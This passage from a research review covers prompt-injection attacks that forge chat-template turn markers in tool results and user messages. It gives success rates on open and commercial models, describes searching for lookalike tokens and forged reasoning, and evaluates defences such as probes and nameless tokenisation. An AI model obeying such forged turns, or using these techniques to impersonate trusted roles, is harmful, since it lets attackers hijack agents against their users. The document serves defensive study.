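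Recognising the text seems to require reasoning. Qwen3-8B normally writes a block of reasoning before it acts, but a setting in its chat template can suppress this. Without reasoning, the success rate of the attack with ordinary subwords fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while that of the attack with reserved ids rose slightly. The identity gap grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Most of the failures were answers with no tool call, which rose from 25% to 64% in a run that tested both settings on the same cases.

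Reasoning helped the attacker here, even though it gives the model a chance to notice that an instruction came from a web page. When it reasoned, the model often worked out from the text that a new turn had begun, a step that a reserved id made unnecessary. Reasoning had a similar but weaker effect on the larger Qwen3-32B, where suppressing it widened the gap from 17.6 to 34.7 points.

The small gap on Qwen3-8B also depends on the particular forgery, so a single figure for a model can mislead even when the measurement is sound. Zhan and colleagues tried a version in which a fake assistant turn reports that the tool call succeeded and a fake user turn then gives the instruction. It worked in about 94% of cases with either encoding. Another version, which ended with the start of an assistant turn agreeing to obey, had a gap of 18.8 points.

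### One vector at the marker's position

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the authority comes from the reserved id's single vector. In all 510 direct-harm cases in the benchmark, they left every token in place and replaced only the vector at each marker's position.

| Input at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| The marker's ordinary subwords | 78.2% | 39.8% |
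| Average of the subwords' vectors | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| Vector of the nearest ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| Vector of another reserved token | 86.9% | 96.1% |

The result is clearer on Llama-3.1 because its two encodings are so far apart. Averaging the marker's subword vectors into one position recovers only part of the attack, while the nearest ordinary token recovers all of it. On this model, a token's authority therefore depends on which region of the vector space it lies in, and ordinary tokens can lie in the same region as reserved ones. So an attacker can get around a safe tokeniser by searching for ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to a marker's.

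The last row shows that the attack doesn't require the correct marker either. On Qwen3-8B, substituting the vector of the end-of-text token ‹|endoftext|› worked as well as using the real turn markers. This is some evidence that an end-of-text token inside a chat prompt acts as a boundary. It doesn't show that the token stops the model from using the earlier text, because the role names and the attacker's instruction were still there around it.

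### What chat training adds

If models learn this authority from conversations, reserved ids should have less of it in a base model. Base models rarely end their turn, so Zhan and colleagues could not count these models' tool calls. Instead, they gave each base model and its chat-trained version the same prompts, ending just before the name of a tool, and compared the scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. This shows whether reserved ids raise or lower the score of the attacker's tool relative to the user's.

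| Model | Effect of reserved ids, base | Effect of reserved ids, chat-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

These are differences between raw scores, so an increase of x multiplies the odds that the model picks the attacker's tool over the user's by exp(x). That factor is about 2,500 for the chat-trained Qwen3-1.7B and about 2 for Qwen3-8B.

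All three pairs moved in the same direction, and the reserved marker had no clear advantage in any of the base models. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to chat training, where a turn marker occurs only where a turn really begins. Its vector therefore becomes a reliable sign that a new instruction may follow, and the model responds to a forged marker in the same way because the vector is the same.

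The size of the effect is less reliable than its direction. Seed-OSS-36B shows the smallest effect among the chat-trained models, yet reserved ids add almost 59 points to its attack success rate on direct harm. The test gave every model the opening of a Qwen tool call, a format Seed-OSS-36B does not use, and this may have hidden part of the effect.

### Complete agent tasks

InjecAgent tests only the agent's next step. Zhan and colleagues also used AgentDojo, where the tools run and an attack counts only if it achieves its goal. The identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks.

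These gaps are smaller partly because the attack succeeds less often overall, and a gap cannot exceed the attack's original success rate. On travel tasks in a second test, encoding the markers as ordinary subwords reduced the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B from 30.2% to 4.7%. On banking tasks with Llama-3.1, the rate fell from 19.1% to 6.7%. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task area in that test, and significant in every run for six of them.

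The effect also occurs with tool-protocol tokens, and Hugging Face's option for splitting special tokens misses many of them. A forged block made only of these tokens closes the tool result and opens a second, fake one. On the four models that have such tokens, its identity gap was between 9.4 and 19.9 points. The block was 18 to 51 points weaker as an attack than a forged system turn on all four, as expected given how little authority the tool role has.

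### A null result on Qwen3-8B

In an earlier experiment, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested why the forged templates found by their automatic search method work. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* reports that splitting the markers into single characters had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, where the probability of generating the attacker's tool call went from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets from the markers reduced it to 0.05%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag, not on particular special tokens.

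Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own cases and got nearly the same result for Qwen3-8B, a fall from 99.998% to 99.860%. When they let the model write its full answer, the same character-by-character split lowered the attacker's success rate by 54 percentage points. They attribute the difference to a ceiling effect. A probability so close to 100% may barely change even if the model's preference for the attacker's tool has weakened a great deal.

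The change is easier to see in odds. If each average is treated as one probability, the odds in favour of the attacker's tool fell by a factor of about 70 on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1, the probability fell from 95.52% to 55.72% in the same test, which looks like a much larger change, but the odds fell by a factor of only 17.

The way Zhan and colleagues reproduced the measurement probably hides a second effect. They supplied the opening of a tool call and compared only the names of the available tools. By that point, the model has skipped its reasoning and can no longer decline to call a tool. When reasoning was off, many of the attacks with split markers failed because the model declined to call one.

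Deng and colleagues chose cases in which their attack had already succeeded and a plain injection had failed. This selection doesn't explain the null result, because it raised the identity gap on Qwen3-8B from 8.1 to 12.8 points. Their broader conclusion is partly right for this model, which recognises markers largely from their text, but it doesn't apply to Llama-3.1 or GLM-4.5.

A tokeniser that treats a marker as text splits it into the usual subwords, not single characters, and Qwen3-8B recognises the marker much more easily from subwords. Turning on safe encoding for this model should therefore bring a benefit closer to 8 points than to 54.

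### When the marker's appearance is enough

The tokenisation study by Yang and colleagues seems to contradict these results more directly. They injected an instruction to reply with a fixed code into a user's message, after a text that the model had to classify or answer a question about. In the main attack, a forged turn closed the user's message, added a one-word assistant reply and opened a new user message containing the instruction.

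When the system message only described the task, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with markers encoded as reserved ids and 92.8% with markers encoded as ordinary subwords. The same instruction with no markers succeeded 62.4% of the time. Adding text that looked like a boundary therefore raised the success rate by 30.4 points, and using reserved ids raised it by only another 7.1. Misspelled markers succeeded 93.0% of the time, about as often as correctly spelled ones encoded as ordinary subwords.

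*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) supports the view that appearance matters. It measured how strongly gpt-oss-20b internally registers a passage as its own reasoning. Removing the reasoning markers lowered the measure only from 85% to 83%, because the style of the passage was enough to keep it high.

But Yang and colleagues' average is also limited by a ceiling. Four of the five models followed the forged turn at least 98% of the time with ordinary subwords, so a reserved id could add at most 2 points for each. Almost the whole difference comes from the fifth, Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, which rose from 67.2% with subwords to 100.0% with reserved ids. With a differently worded instruction, however, Ministral-3-8B obeyed about two-thirds of the time in all three conditions, so neither the markers nor their ids made a difference, even though its rate had room to rise.

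The results changed when Yang and colleagues added a short warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | No markers | Ordinary subwords | Reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
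| gpt-oss-20b | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Averaging these rates gives 26.5 points for the reserved id and 9.7 for the marker's appearance, the reverse of the earlier order. On Llama-3.1 and Ministral-3-8B, the warning stops almost every plain injection but hardly any forged turns with reserved ids. The model can follow both the warning and the attacker's instruction, because the forged boundary makes that instruction appear to lie outside the user's original message. The warning has no effect on gpt-oss-20b, so there is no defense for the markers to bypass. Almost no injection of any kind works on Gemma-4-31B.

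### Why the results differ

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results for it disagree. The table shows those results. For the tool result, the first column is the injection with plain role labels.

| Where the attacker's text is | Forged turn | No markers | Ordinary subwords | Reserved ids | Value of the ids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, no warning | user | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.3 |
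| User's message, with warning | user | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% | 48.3 |
| User's message, no warning | system | 63.2% | 90.9% | 25.7% | −65.2 |
| Tool result, direct harm | system | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 58.2 |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the prompt. The clearest evidence is in the first two rows, which have the same model, forged turn and attacker's instruction and differ only in the warning. The warning raises the effect of the reserved ids from almost nothing to 48.3 points.

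The last two rows suggest that the effect of reserved ids also depends on the channel. Both attacks close the current turn, open a system turn containing the instruction, and then reopen a user turn. Reserved ids make this attack much stronger in a tool result but much weaker in a user's message.

A likely reason is that, without the forged boundary, an instruction in a tool result is just part of a web page or file, which has the least authority, while one in a user's message is part of the request the model is supposed to follow. In a user's message, reserved ids can even work against the attacker, since they move the instruction out of that message and leave an empty user message at the end. The warning reduces the difference between the two channels because it tells the model to treat the user's message as data as well.

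This explanation also fits the results from other models. In ChatInject, gpt-oss-120b obeyed a plain instruction in a tool result 0.3% of the time, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b obeyed one in a user's message 98.0% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8-27B followed a forged tool result 66.2% of the time with reserved ids and 14.5% without them, even with no warning. The text of a tool result does little to make the model obey unless real markers support it.

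The attackers' goals also differ. One study's instruction asks only for a harmless code, which a model may provide to anyone, whereas the InjecAgent cases ask for a damaging action or private data. If a model is less likely to comply with the second kind of request, the markers have more room to raise the success rate. Neither study gave one model the same instruction in both channels, so their results cannot separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the request.

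## Lookalike markers and models trained to resist them

When a typed marker is encoded as ordinary subwords, it loses its reserved id, but the model still receives the marker's text, the layout around it and the style of the injected message. Lookalike markers rely on these cues. Zhan and colleagues measured what reserved ids add to an attack, and also let an attacker search for substitutes once the ids were removed. For each model, the attacker tried 115 to 133 spellings, picked the one that worked best on one set of cases and used it on another set.

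On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time when the attacker could use reserved ids. Without them, the best of six fixed respellings succeeded 52.8% of the time, and the best spelling found by the search succeeded 92.2% of the time. On GLM-4.5, the corresponding rates were 72.0%, 26.3% and 70.4%. On three of the four models, the search selected ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to those of the real markers, so a working substitute doesn't have to look like a marker to a person.

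### A simple rule that training does not enforce

In principle, a model could ignore every imitation. If the tokeniser works correctly, only the chat template can produce a real boundary token. To find out who wrote a passage, the model has to go back to the last boundary token before it and read the role that follows:

```
true_role(ids, position):
    for k from position down to 0:
        if ids[k] is start_id: return ids[k + 1]
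```

Edelman and colleagues showed that this is easy for a language model by designing a network with only two attention layers that does it. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it, so a role name such as "user" picks up a record of whether a start marker precedes it. The second layer then finds the most recent role name with such a record. Slightly simplified, it gives position j the score

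score(j) = κj + β(n_j + s_j + ηf_j)

Here n_j is 1 if the token is the name of a role, s_j is 1 if a real start marker precedes it, and f_j is 1 if a fake one does. The κ term gives more weight to later positions, and β is large enough to outweigh it. The value of η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a fake marker counts. At 0 the network follows the correct rule, and at 1 it treats any text that looks like a marker as a real one.

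In a conversation without fake markers, f_j is 0 everywhere, so the network gives the same output for every η. Training on such conversations therefore does not favor η = 0, and a model can learn to accept fake markers while making no mistakes on its training data.

A model can also use style as a shortcut, often identifying who is speaking without reading any markers, because in training conversations a short request nearly always comes from the user and a block of structured data nearly always comes from a tool. Researchers call it role confusion when a model attributes text to the wrong role, and role spoofing is an attack that causes this error on purpose. Edelman and colleagues prove only that ordinary data cannot rule out these shortcuts, not that training leads to any particular one.

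### Commercial models and the forged user

Edelman and colleagues tested commercial models on AgentDojo's workspace tasks in October 2026. For each model, they drew over 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The injected text, which arrived in a tool result, continued the conversation with a fake reply to the user's request, a fake user message asking for the attacker's task, and a fake tool call with its result. The template's real closing marker then ended that fake result, so the sequence looked complete.

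A model may refuse a harmful task no matter who asks for it, so the researchers ran a control in which the real user asked for the attacker's task directly after the first task was finished. The ratio in the table is the injection's success rate divided by the control's. The last column comes from a separate test.

| Model | User asks | Injection asks | Ratio | Injection success in the separate tool-use test |
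|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 98.5% |

A ratio near 100% means the model obeyed the forged user about as often as the real one. Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error. The ratio is a poor measure of total danger, which also depends on how many harmful tasks a model accepts from anyone. Opus 5, for example, has the highest ratio in the table but carried out fewer than a third of the attacker's tasks.

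The tool-use test removes the complication of refusals by drawing the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of 24, so an attacker's task doesn't stand out by its content. The tasks cover settings such as email, calendars and bank accounts, and each ends in a specific tool call, so a model cannot pass by doing nothing. Without an attack, all the models made the correct call more than 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted over a quarter of the injections in this test, but its ratio of 96.3% on AgentDojo shows that this resistance doesn't carry over to other tasks.

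The test put injected text into the tool result unchanged, an advantage the attacker would not have with many real tools. Tools often escape such text, which means replacing characters such as line breaks and quotation marks with codes. This disturbs the layout that a forged turn imitates. Escaping helped against the attack, but how much depended on the format. AgentDojo normally escapes tool results by writing them in YAML, a format for structured data. With YAML, the attack on GPT-5.4 still reached 86.6% of the control rate, but the attack on Opus 5 failed. When the researchers switched to JSON, another such format, and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the attack reached 82.6% of the control rate on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Opus 5.

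Edelman and colleagues say the software split all marker strings in tool results into ordinary subwords. Customers normally can't inspect a hosted model's token ids, so for hosted models this claim depends on the companies' encoders working as intended.

These results look worse for defenders than those of Zhan and colleagues on open models. The difference may be partly because this attack forges a whole exchange instead of a single system instruction.

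### Separating content from structure

A convincing forged user message imitates both the layout of a turn and the way people write requests. To test which imitation misleads a model, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked them a yes-or-no question about whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result.

In the content test, they merged several real messages into one, so the style changed partway through without a real or fake boundary. In the structure test, they added fake markers to messages filled with random web text, so that style gave no clue. They tried several marker styles on each model and reported the most effective one.

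Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with fake structure alone. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that models use both kinds of cue than that a particular model always favours one.

### Measuring role confusion inside a model

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, first published in March 2026, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell studied the content cues by training role probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. At each token, this state is a long vector h. The probe learns a weight vector w_r and a constant b_r for each role r, and gives that role a probability proportional to exp(w_r · h + b_r).

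In real conversations, user messages have user markers and also sound like user messages, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. To avoid this, the researchers took passages from the web and wrapped each passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only how the markers change the model's internal state.

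They then applied the probes to real conversations with the wrong markers. When they put user messages inside tool markers, the probes gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% on four open models, and the tool role no more than 20%. In gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, even inside user markers.

These scores also predict which attacks work. In one experiment, the researchers wrapped the same command to upload a secret file in 212 different framings and hid it in web pages. Some framings stated that the text came from the user. Others used fake chat headers copied from other models, which are lookalike markers. Before the model generated anything, the researchers measured how strongly the command registered as user text. In 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores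 to 70% in the group with the highest.

A second experiment used forged reasoning that justified a harmful request. Over 626 attempts, success rose from 9% to 90% as the text registered more strongly as the model's own reasoning. Rewriting the forgeries in a neutral style, with the same argument, cut average success from 61% to 10%, so style is probably one cause of the failure. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

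Real role labels can strongly affect a model's behaviour, so Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries dissolve inside the model goes too far as a general claim. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning, repeated it word for word under a different role and asked the model to check it. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model named and rejected the error significantly more often under the new role, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

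Part of that gain may come from showing the claim twice, since the baseline showed it only once. A cleaner comparison is between two roles that both included the extra copy. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose by 60.0 points when the copy was a user message and by 3.3 points when it was a calculator's result. Each condition had only 30 cases, but a difference that large is hard to explain if the model ignores role labels. Real labels evidently influence models, though a strong imitation of style can outweigh them.

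### Training models to rank instructions

The most common response to prompt injection is to train a model on the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses and C_i the set that the i-th role's instructions allow, starting with the highest role:

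B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if this set is not empty, and B_(i−1) otherwise

So the model should follow a lower role only where that role is compatible with everything above it.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking. Each exercise has a high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program can check whether an answer obeys it. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, and training rewards the answers that obey the instruction.

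Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%. Robustness also improved against an attack that inserts a fake system message, which the training had not included. This result alone is not evidence about forged markers, because a fake system message can be written in plain words or with marker strings.

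The formula takes each instruction's role as given, which limits this defence. A model that ranks roles perfectly but mistakes a forged system turn for a real one will put the attacker's instructions first. Better ranking protects the model against instructions it recognises as coming from a tool, but may help an attacker whose forgery succeeds.

Some evidence also suggests that models give a real role less weight than the hierarchy assumes. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they reached 14 open models. In tasks about choosing a tool or writing a file, they sent an operator's policy first, either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or as a user message with the same written label. Every model followed the policy less often when it came in the real role, including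 gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained on the hierarchy. The gap ranged from 6.41 to 48.75 percentage points and appeared with reasoning on or off. The labels were ordinary descriptions such as "Operator policy for this deployment", and they did not test forged markers. But the results show that a written claim about who is speaking can count for more than the role that carries the message.

### Training on examples of attacks

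StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are trained more narrowly, to ignore instructions that appear inside data. StruQ formats the request as a structured query, and SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhan and colleagues suggest testing these models with forged turns that have the same text but different token ids, though they did not run the test. It would show whether the training reduced the authority of reserved ids or only taught the models to resist certain wording.

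Whether such training stops forged markers probably depends on whether the examples contain them. Edelman and colleagues first studied this in small two-layer networks that had to work out whether the last message came from the user or a tool. After training on normal conversations, the networks relied on content, so text in the wrong style fooled them but fake markers alone did not.

The researchers then also trained the networks on messages written in the style of the wrong role, teaching them to respond according to the true role. Attacks based on style stopped working, but fake markers alone now fooled the networks, and attacks that combined style and markers remained almost as effective as before. The networks had switched from relying on content to relying on structure, but they had not learned to distinguish real markers from fake ones because nothing in their training required it.

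A larger experiment had a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who sent a given snippet. They trained one copy on attacks that used only content and the other on attacks with fake markers. The table shows how often each copy answered correctly on attacks it had not seen in training.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained on content attacks | Trained on fake markers |
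|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Misleading content only | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own markers, typed as text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Other fake markers | 0.0% | 36.2% | 100.0% |

A model trained to resist content-based attacks remained completely vulnerable to a typed copy of its own chat format. This could explain why a commercial model might resist many familiar injections but still follow a forged user message.

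The last column is more encouraging for developers because a model trained on a few styles of fake marker also recognised styles it had never seen, including its own. Training on both kinds of attack may therefore well work against both, but Edelman and colleagues did not report a model trained on both. They also measured only whether the model named the right sender, and a model that can do this when asked may still obey an injection during a task.

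### Adding the role to every token

A chat template marks a role only at the start and end of a message. Some researchers have proposed role embeddings or segment embeddings, which mark it on every token. The server knows which message each token belongs to, so it can add a learned vector for that role to the token's own vector:

x_i = e(token_i) + r(role_i)

An attacker who controls a tool result can choose its tokens, and therefore their embeddings e(token_i), but not the role vector r(role_i). Even a perfect copy of a user turn would carry the tool's role vector on every token. An ordinary token whose embedding resembles that of a real marker would also carry the tool's role vector.

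Another design leaves gaps between the position numbers of neighbouring messages, so that typed text cannot produce the jump that marks a real boundary. Its inventors had found that fine-tuned models often identified roles by shortcuts, such as the type of task or how close the text was to the beginning. Yet another design feeds each role into the model as a separate stream.

According to Edelman and colleagues, the studies behind these designs report better resistance to prompt injection, but none tested forged special tokens. In theory the designs should resist such tokens well because they give the model information that an attacker cannot alter, but the model still has to learn to use it. If style, markers and role vectors always agree during training, a model can keep relying on style, just as it can learn to accept fake markers. These methods also require changes to the model and further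 training, so an operator can't switch them on for an existing model.

### Detecting a mismatch with role probes

A detector can use the server's record of who sent each message even if the model ignores that record. It compares the true role of a passage with the role the model seems to assign to it, and raises an alarm when they differ.

Edelman and colleagues first asked the model who had sent each passage. This worked on 1,000 injected conversations for both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. When they added a sentence before the injection telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

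They got better results from a linear probe that estimates, for every token, whether the model's internal state is that of a tool result. They trained it on fake conversations with correct markers and random words, so it never saw an attack or a meaningful sentence. If any token in a real tool result looks enough like text from another source, the detector flags the whole result. Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents an attacker from hiding a short injection in a long harmless page.

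The probe still caught every injection that carried the misleading sentence. In a wider test, it detected more than 99% of attacks without a false alarm. Those attacks ranged from simple imitations of style to complete forged turns with fake markers, so this is one of the few defences tested directly against fake markers. It also outperformed probes trained on examples of injections and probes like those of Ye and colleagues, even after the researchers picked the best of more than 100 variants.

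The test counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, which is reasonable for a safeguard because the model handles the others by itself. The probe raised no false alarms on about 2,150 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 0.14%, or 140 in 100,000 tool results. The researchers did not report a test against an attacker who searches for text that deceives both the model and the probe.

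A role probe also misses injections that don't pretend to come from someone else. Many attacks only tell the AI to ignore its instructions, and other signals may detect these better. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors on 2,000 varied attacks per model. They measured each detector by the chance that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

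Gupta and Tembey, who work for a security company, adapted a role probe from Ye and colleagues. Their version measured only how much a text resembled a system message. It scored 0.707 on a Qwen model, the lowest of the five, and 0.770 on a Gemma model, the second highest. On Qwen, it did better on successful attacks (0.822) than on failed ones (0.631), as one would expect if role confusion helps attacks succeed. A detector that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction scored 0.949 on successful attacks on Qwen. Gupta and Tembey did not test the newer probe by Edelman and colleagues.

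All of these detectors need access to the model's internal state, so AI companies and operators who run open models can use them, but customers of a hosted service can't. Edelman and colleagues mention that Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

A probe that accurately predicts a model's behavior doesn't by itself provide a way to correct it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B's internal state to predict with 97% accuracy whether the model would follow the system or the user. Shifting that state along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while a different direction, averaged from four probes, raised it to 53.0%. The conflicts concerned matters such as output format, and the study did not use forged markers.

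An operator also cannot assume that a model will stop once it notices an attack. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. The surrounding software therefore has to respond to the probe's flag, for example by withholding the tool result or blocking the next tool call.

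## Defences at the tokeniser and what they cost

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change the text it receives or the way the tokeniser encodes that text. The simplest defences search untrusted text for marker strings and refuse or alter whatever matches. Others leave the text unchanged and restrict which token ids the tokeniser can encode it as. None of them stops an injection written in plain English, and some damage legitimate messages.

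### One message under six defences

A user might ask a support chatbot based on Qwen3, "Why does my log end with ‹|im_end|›?" With default settings, the tokeniser turns the typed marker into its reserved id, so the user's turn seems to end before the question mark.

| Defence | What the model receives | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the message | Nothing | The answer |
| Delete the marker | "Why does my log end with ?" | The subject of the question |
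| Mask the marker | "Why does my log end with REMOVED?" | The name of the marker |
| Swap in similar characters | The question with a full-width copy of the marker | The exact characters, which matter in code |
| Encode the whole prompt as subwords | The full question, with no reserved turn markers around it | The format the model was trained on |
| Encode template and content separately | The full question inside a properly marked turn | Nothing |

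Rejecting input that contains marker strings is the strictest method, and the user at least learns that something went wrong. Zhan and colleagues mention hosted APIs that do this. But rejection also blocks honest questions about the markers.

Deleting a marker string from user text can create a new one. For example, if a filter deletes the word STOP from STSTOPOP, the remaining letters form STOP again. The same happens with marker strings when a filter makes only one pass. Repeating the search until nothing matches solves this, and the loop always ends because each deletion shortens the text. The filter has to check for every marker on each pass, since removing one can complete another.

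Even a correct filter loses information, because a message produces the same output with or without a marker that the filter removes.

Masking puts a placeholder between the two halves, which keeps them from joining. The placeholder also indicates to the model that something is missing, but the model still can't answer a question about which marker the log contained.

Replacing a marker's characters with similar ones keeps the message readable, but software that later normalises Unicode can turn full-width characters back into ordinary ones and so restore the marker. The right replacement also depends on the model. DeepSeek's tool markers contain full-width bars, so a filter that replaces every ordinary bar with a full-width one could complete a DeepSeek marker that an attacker had deliberately written with ordinary bars.

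Encoding the whole prompt as subwords splits the template's markers along with the user's, so the model can no longer tell the two apart by their token ids. The usual library option for this also leaves many tool markers whole. Encoding the user's text separately from the template avoids both problems, but a marker typed by the user still looks like a boundary to the model.

### Nameless tokenisation

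Yang and colleagues call their version of separate encoding "nameless tokenisation". A nameless token has an id and a learned vector, but the encoder will not convert any text into that id. The method needs no change to the model.

The developer first makes a second copy of the tokeniser, the content encoder. In this copy, the table of added tokens is empty, and the step that automatically adds start and end tokens is off. The vocabulary and the subword model stay the same. The software then builds each prompt in four steps:

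1. It runs the chat template with a placeholder where the user's message belongs. For the log question, the result contains ‹|im_start|›, the word "user", a line break, the placeholder and ‹|im_end|›.
2. It cuts this text at every marker and replaces each marker with its reserved id. The user's words are not there yet, so every marker must come from the template.
3. It puts the user's message back in place of the placeholder and joins it to the template's ordinary text on either side.
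4. It passes each unbroken stretch of text to the content encoder.

```
layout = apply_chat_template(messages with placeholders)
ids = []
run = ""
for piece in cut_at_markers(layout):
    if piece is a marker:
        append content_ids(run) to ids
        append reserved_id(piece) to ids
        run = ""
    else:
        run = run + restore_messages(piece)
append content_ids(run) to ids
```

In the example, "user", the line break and the whole question form one stretch of text between two reserved ids. The tokeniser splits the marker in the question into ordinary subwords, and the real end-of-turn token comes after the question mark.

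The software has to cut the text before restoring the message, or it would cut at the user's marker as well. It joins the message to the neighbouring template text because a subword model may split a word differently when the text before it changes. With the text joined, the model receives the same stretches as in standard tokenisation, so an ordinary message produces the same ids as before.

### The guarantee and its conditions

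Let C be the set of reserved ids that the chat template uses, and E(t) the set of ids that the content encoder produces for a string t. The guarantee is:

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every string t

When the table of added tokens is empty, only the subword model can output ids. No text that a user types can then produce a control id, as long as all the ids in C lie outside the base vocabulary.

Five of Kimi-K2's tool-protocol tokens break this condition. For such models, Zhan and colleagues describe a stricter encoder. It considers every way to divide the text into vocabulary entries, discards any that use a reserved id, and picks one of the shortest that remain. At least one always remains, because a byte-level vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 bytes and can encode any text with those alone. On Kimi-K2, this encoder excluded all five ids, and its output decoded to exactly the original text.

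Yang and colleagues also tested the guarantee on their 16,415 altered marker strings. Without a defence, 27.3% of the strings put a reserved id into the sequence. That share fell to 5.1% with the library's `split_special_tokens` option and to zero with nameless tokenisation. The option performed worst on Qwen3.8-27B, where the share was 18.3%. This is unsurprising because only two of the eight markers in that model's template are declared special.

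Exact-match filters also blocked every variant, but the test probably did not include the joining fault, because Yang and colleagues list no variants with one marker inside another.

The guarantee covers only the conversion of text to token ids. A caller who can send token ids directly can still include reserved ones, and so can any part of the application that builds prompts without using the protected function.

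### Usefulness and attack success under each defence

The next table compares the defences on Yang and colleagues' tests. "Ordinary tasks" gives accuracy on harmless questions, and "probe" is the delimiter fidelity probe, in which models must copy, name, count or redact their own markers. Higher is better in these two columns, while the others give attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks | Probe | Forged user turn | Forged user turn, with warning | Forged system turn | Forged tool result |
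|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 8.5% | 99.9% | 69.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% |
| Deletion | 89.1% | 2.2% | 74.6% | 42.5% | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Masking | 89.0% | 23.0% | 77.8% | 37.7% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Similar characters | 88.6% | 24.1% | 94.7% | 47.3% | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Nameless tokenisation | 88.9% | 59.9% | 92.8% | 43.4% | 68.0% | 7.4% |

The figures are averages over five models, except in the last column, which covers the two models whose templates have a tool role. The warning column is calculated from each model's published results. The warning is a one-sentence instruction in the system message to treat the user's message as data.

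No defence clearly lowered scores on ordinary tasks. Four of the five models scored the same under every condition, and the small differences come from gpt-oss-20b, whose results vary between runs.

With nameless tokenisation, which keeps the text intact, the models in the probe copied 74.0% of the blocks correctly and named the first marker in 81.2%. With any of the three filters, they copied none correctly and named the first marker in at most 9.2%. On redaction, however, masking scored 50.0% and nameless tokenisation 41.6%, probably because replacing a plain placeholder is easier than finding the markers. Even with nameless tokenisation, the models counted the markers correctly only 42.8% of the time.

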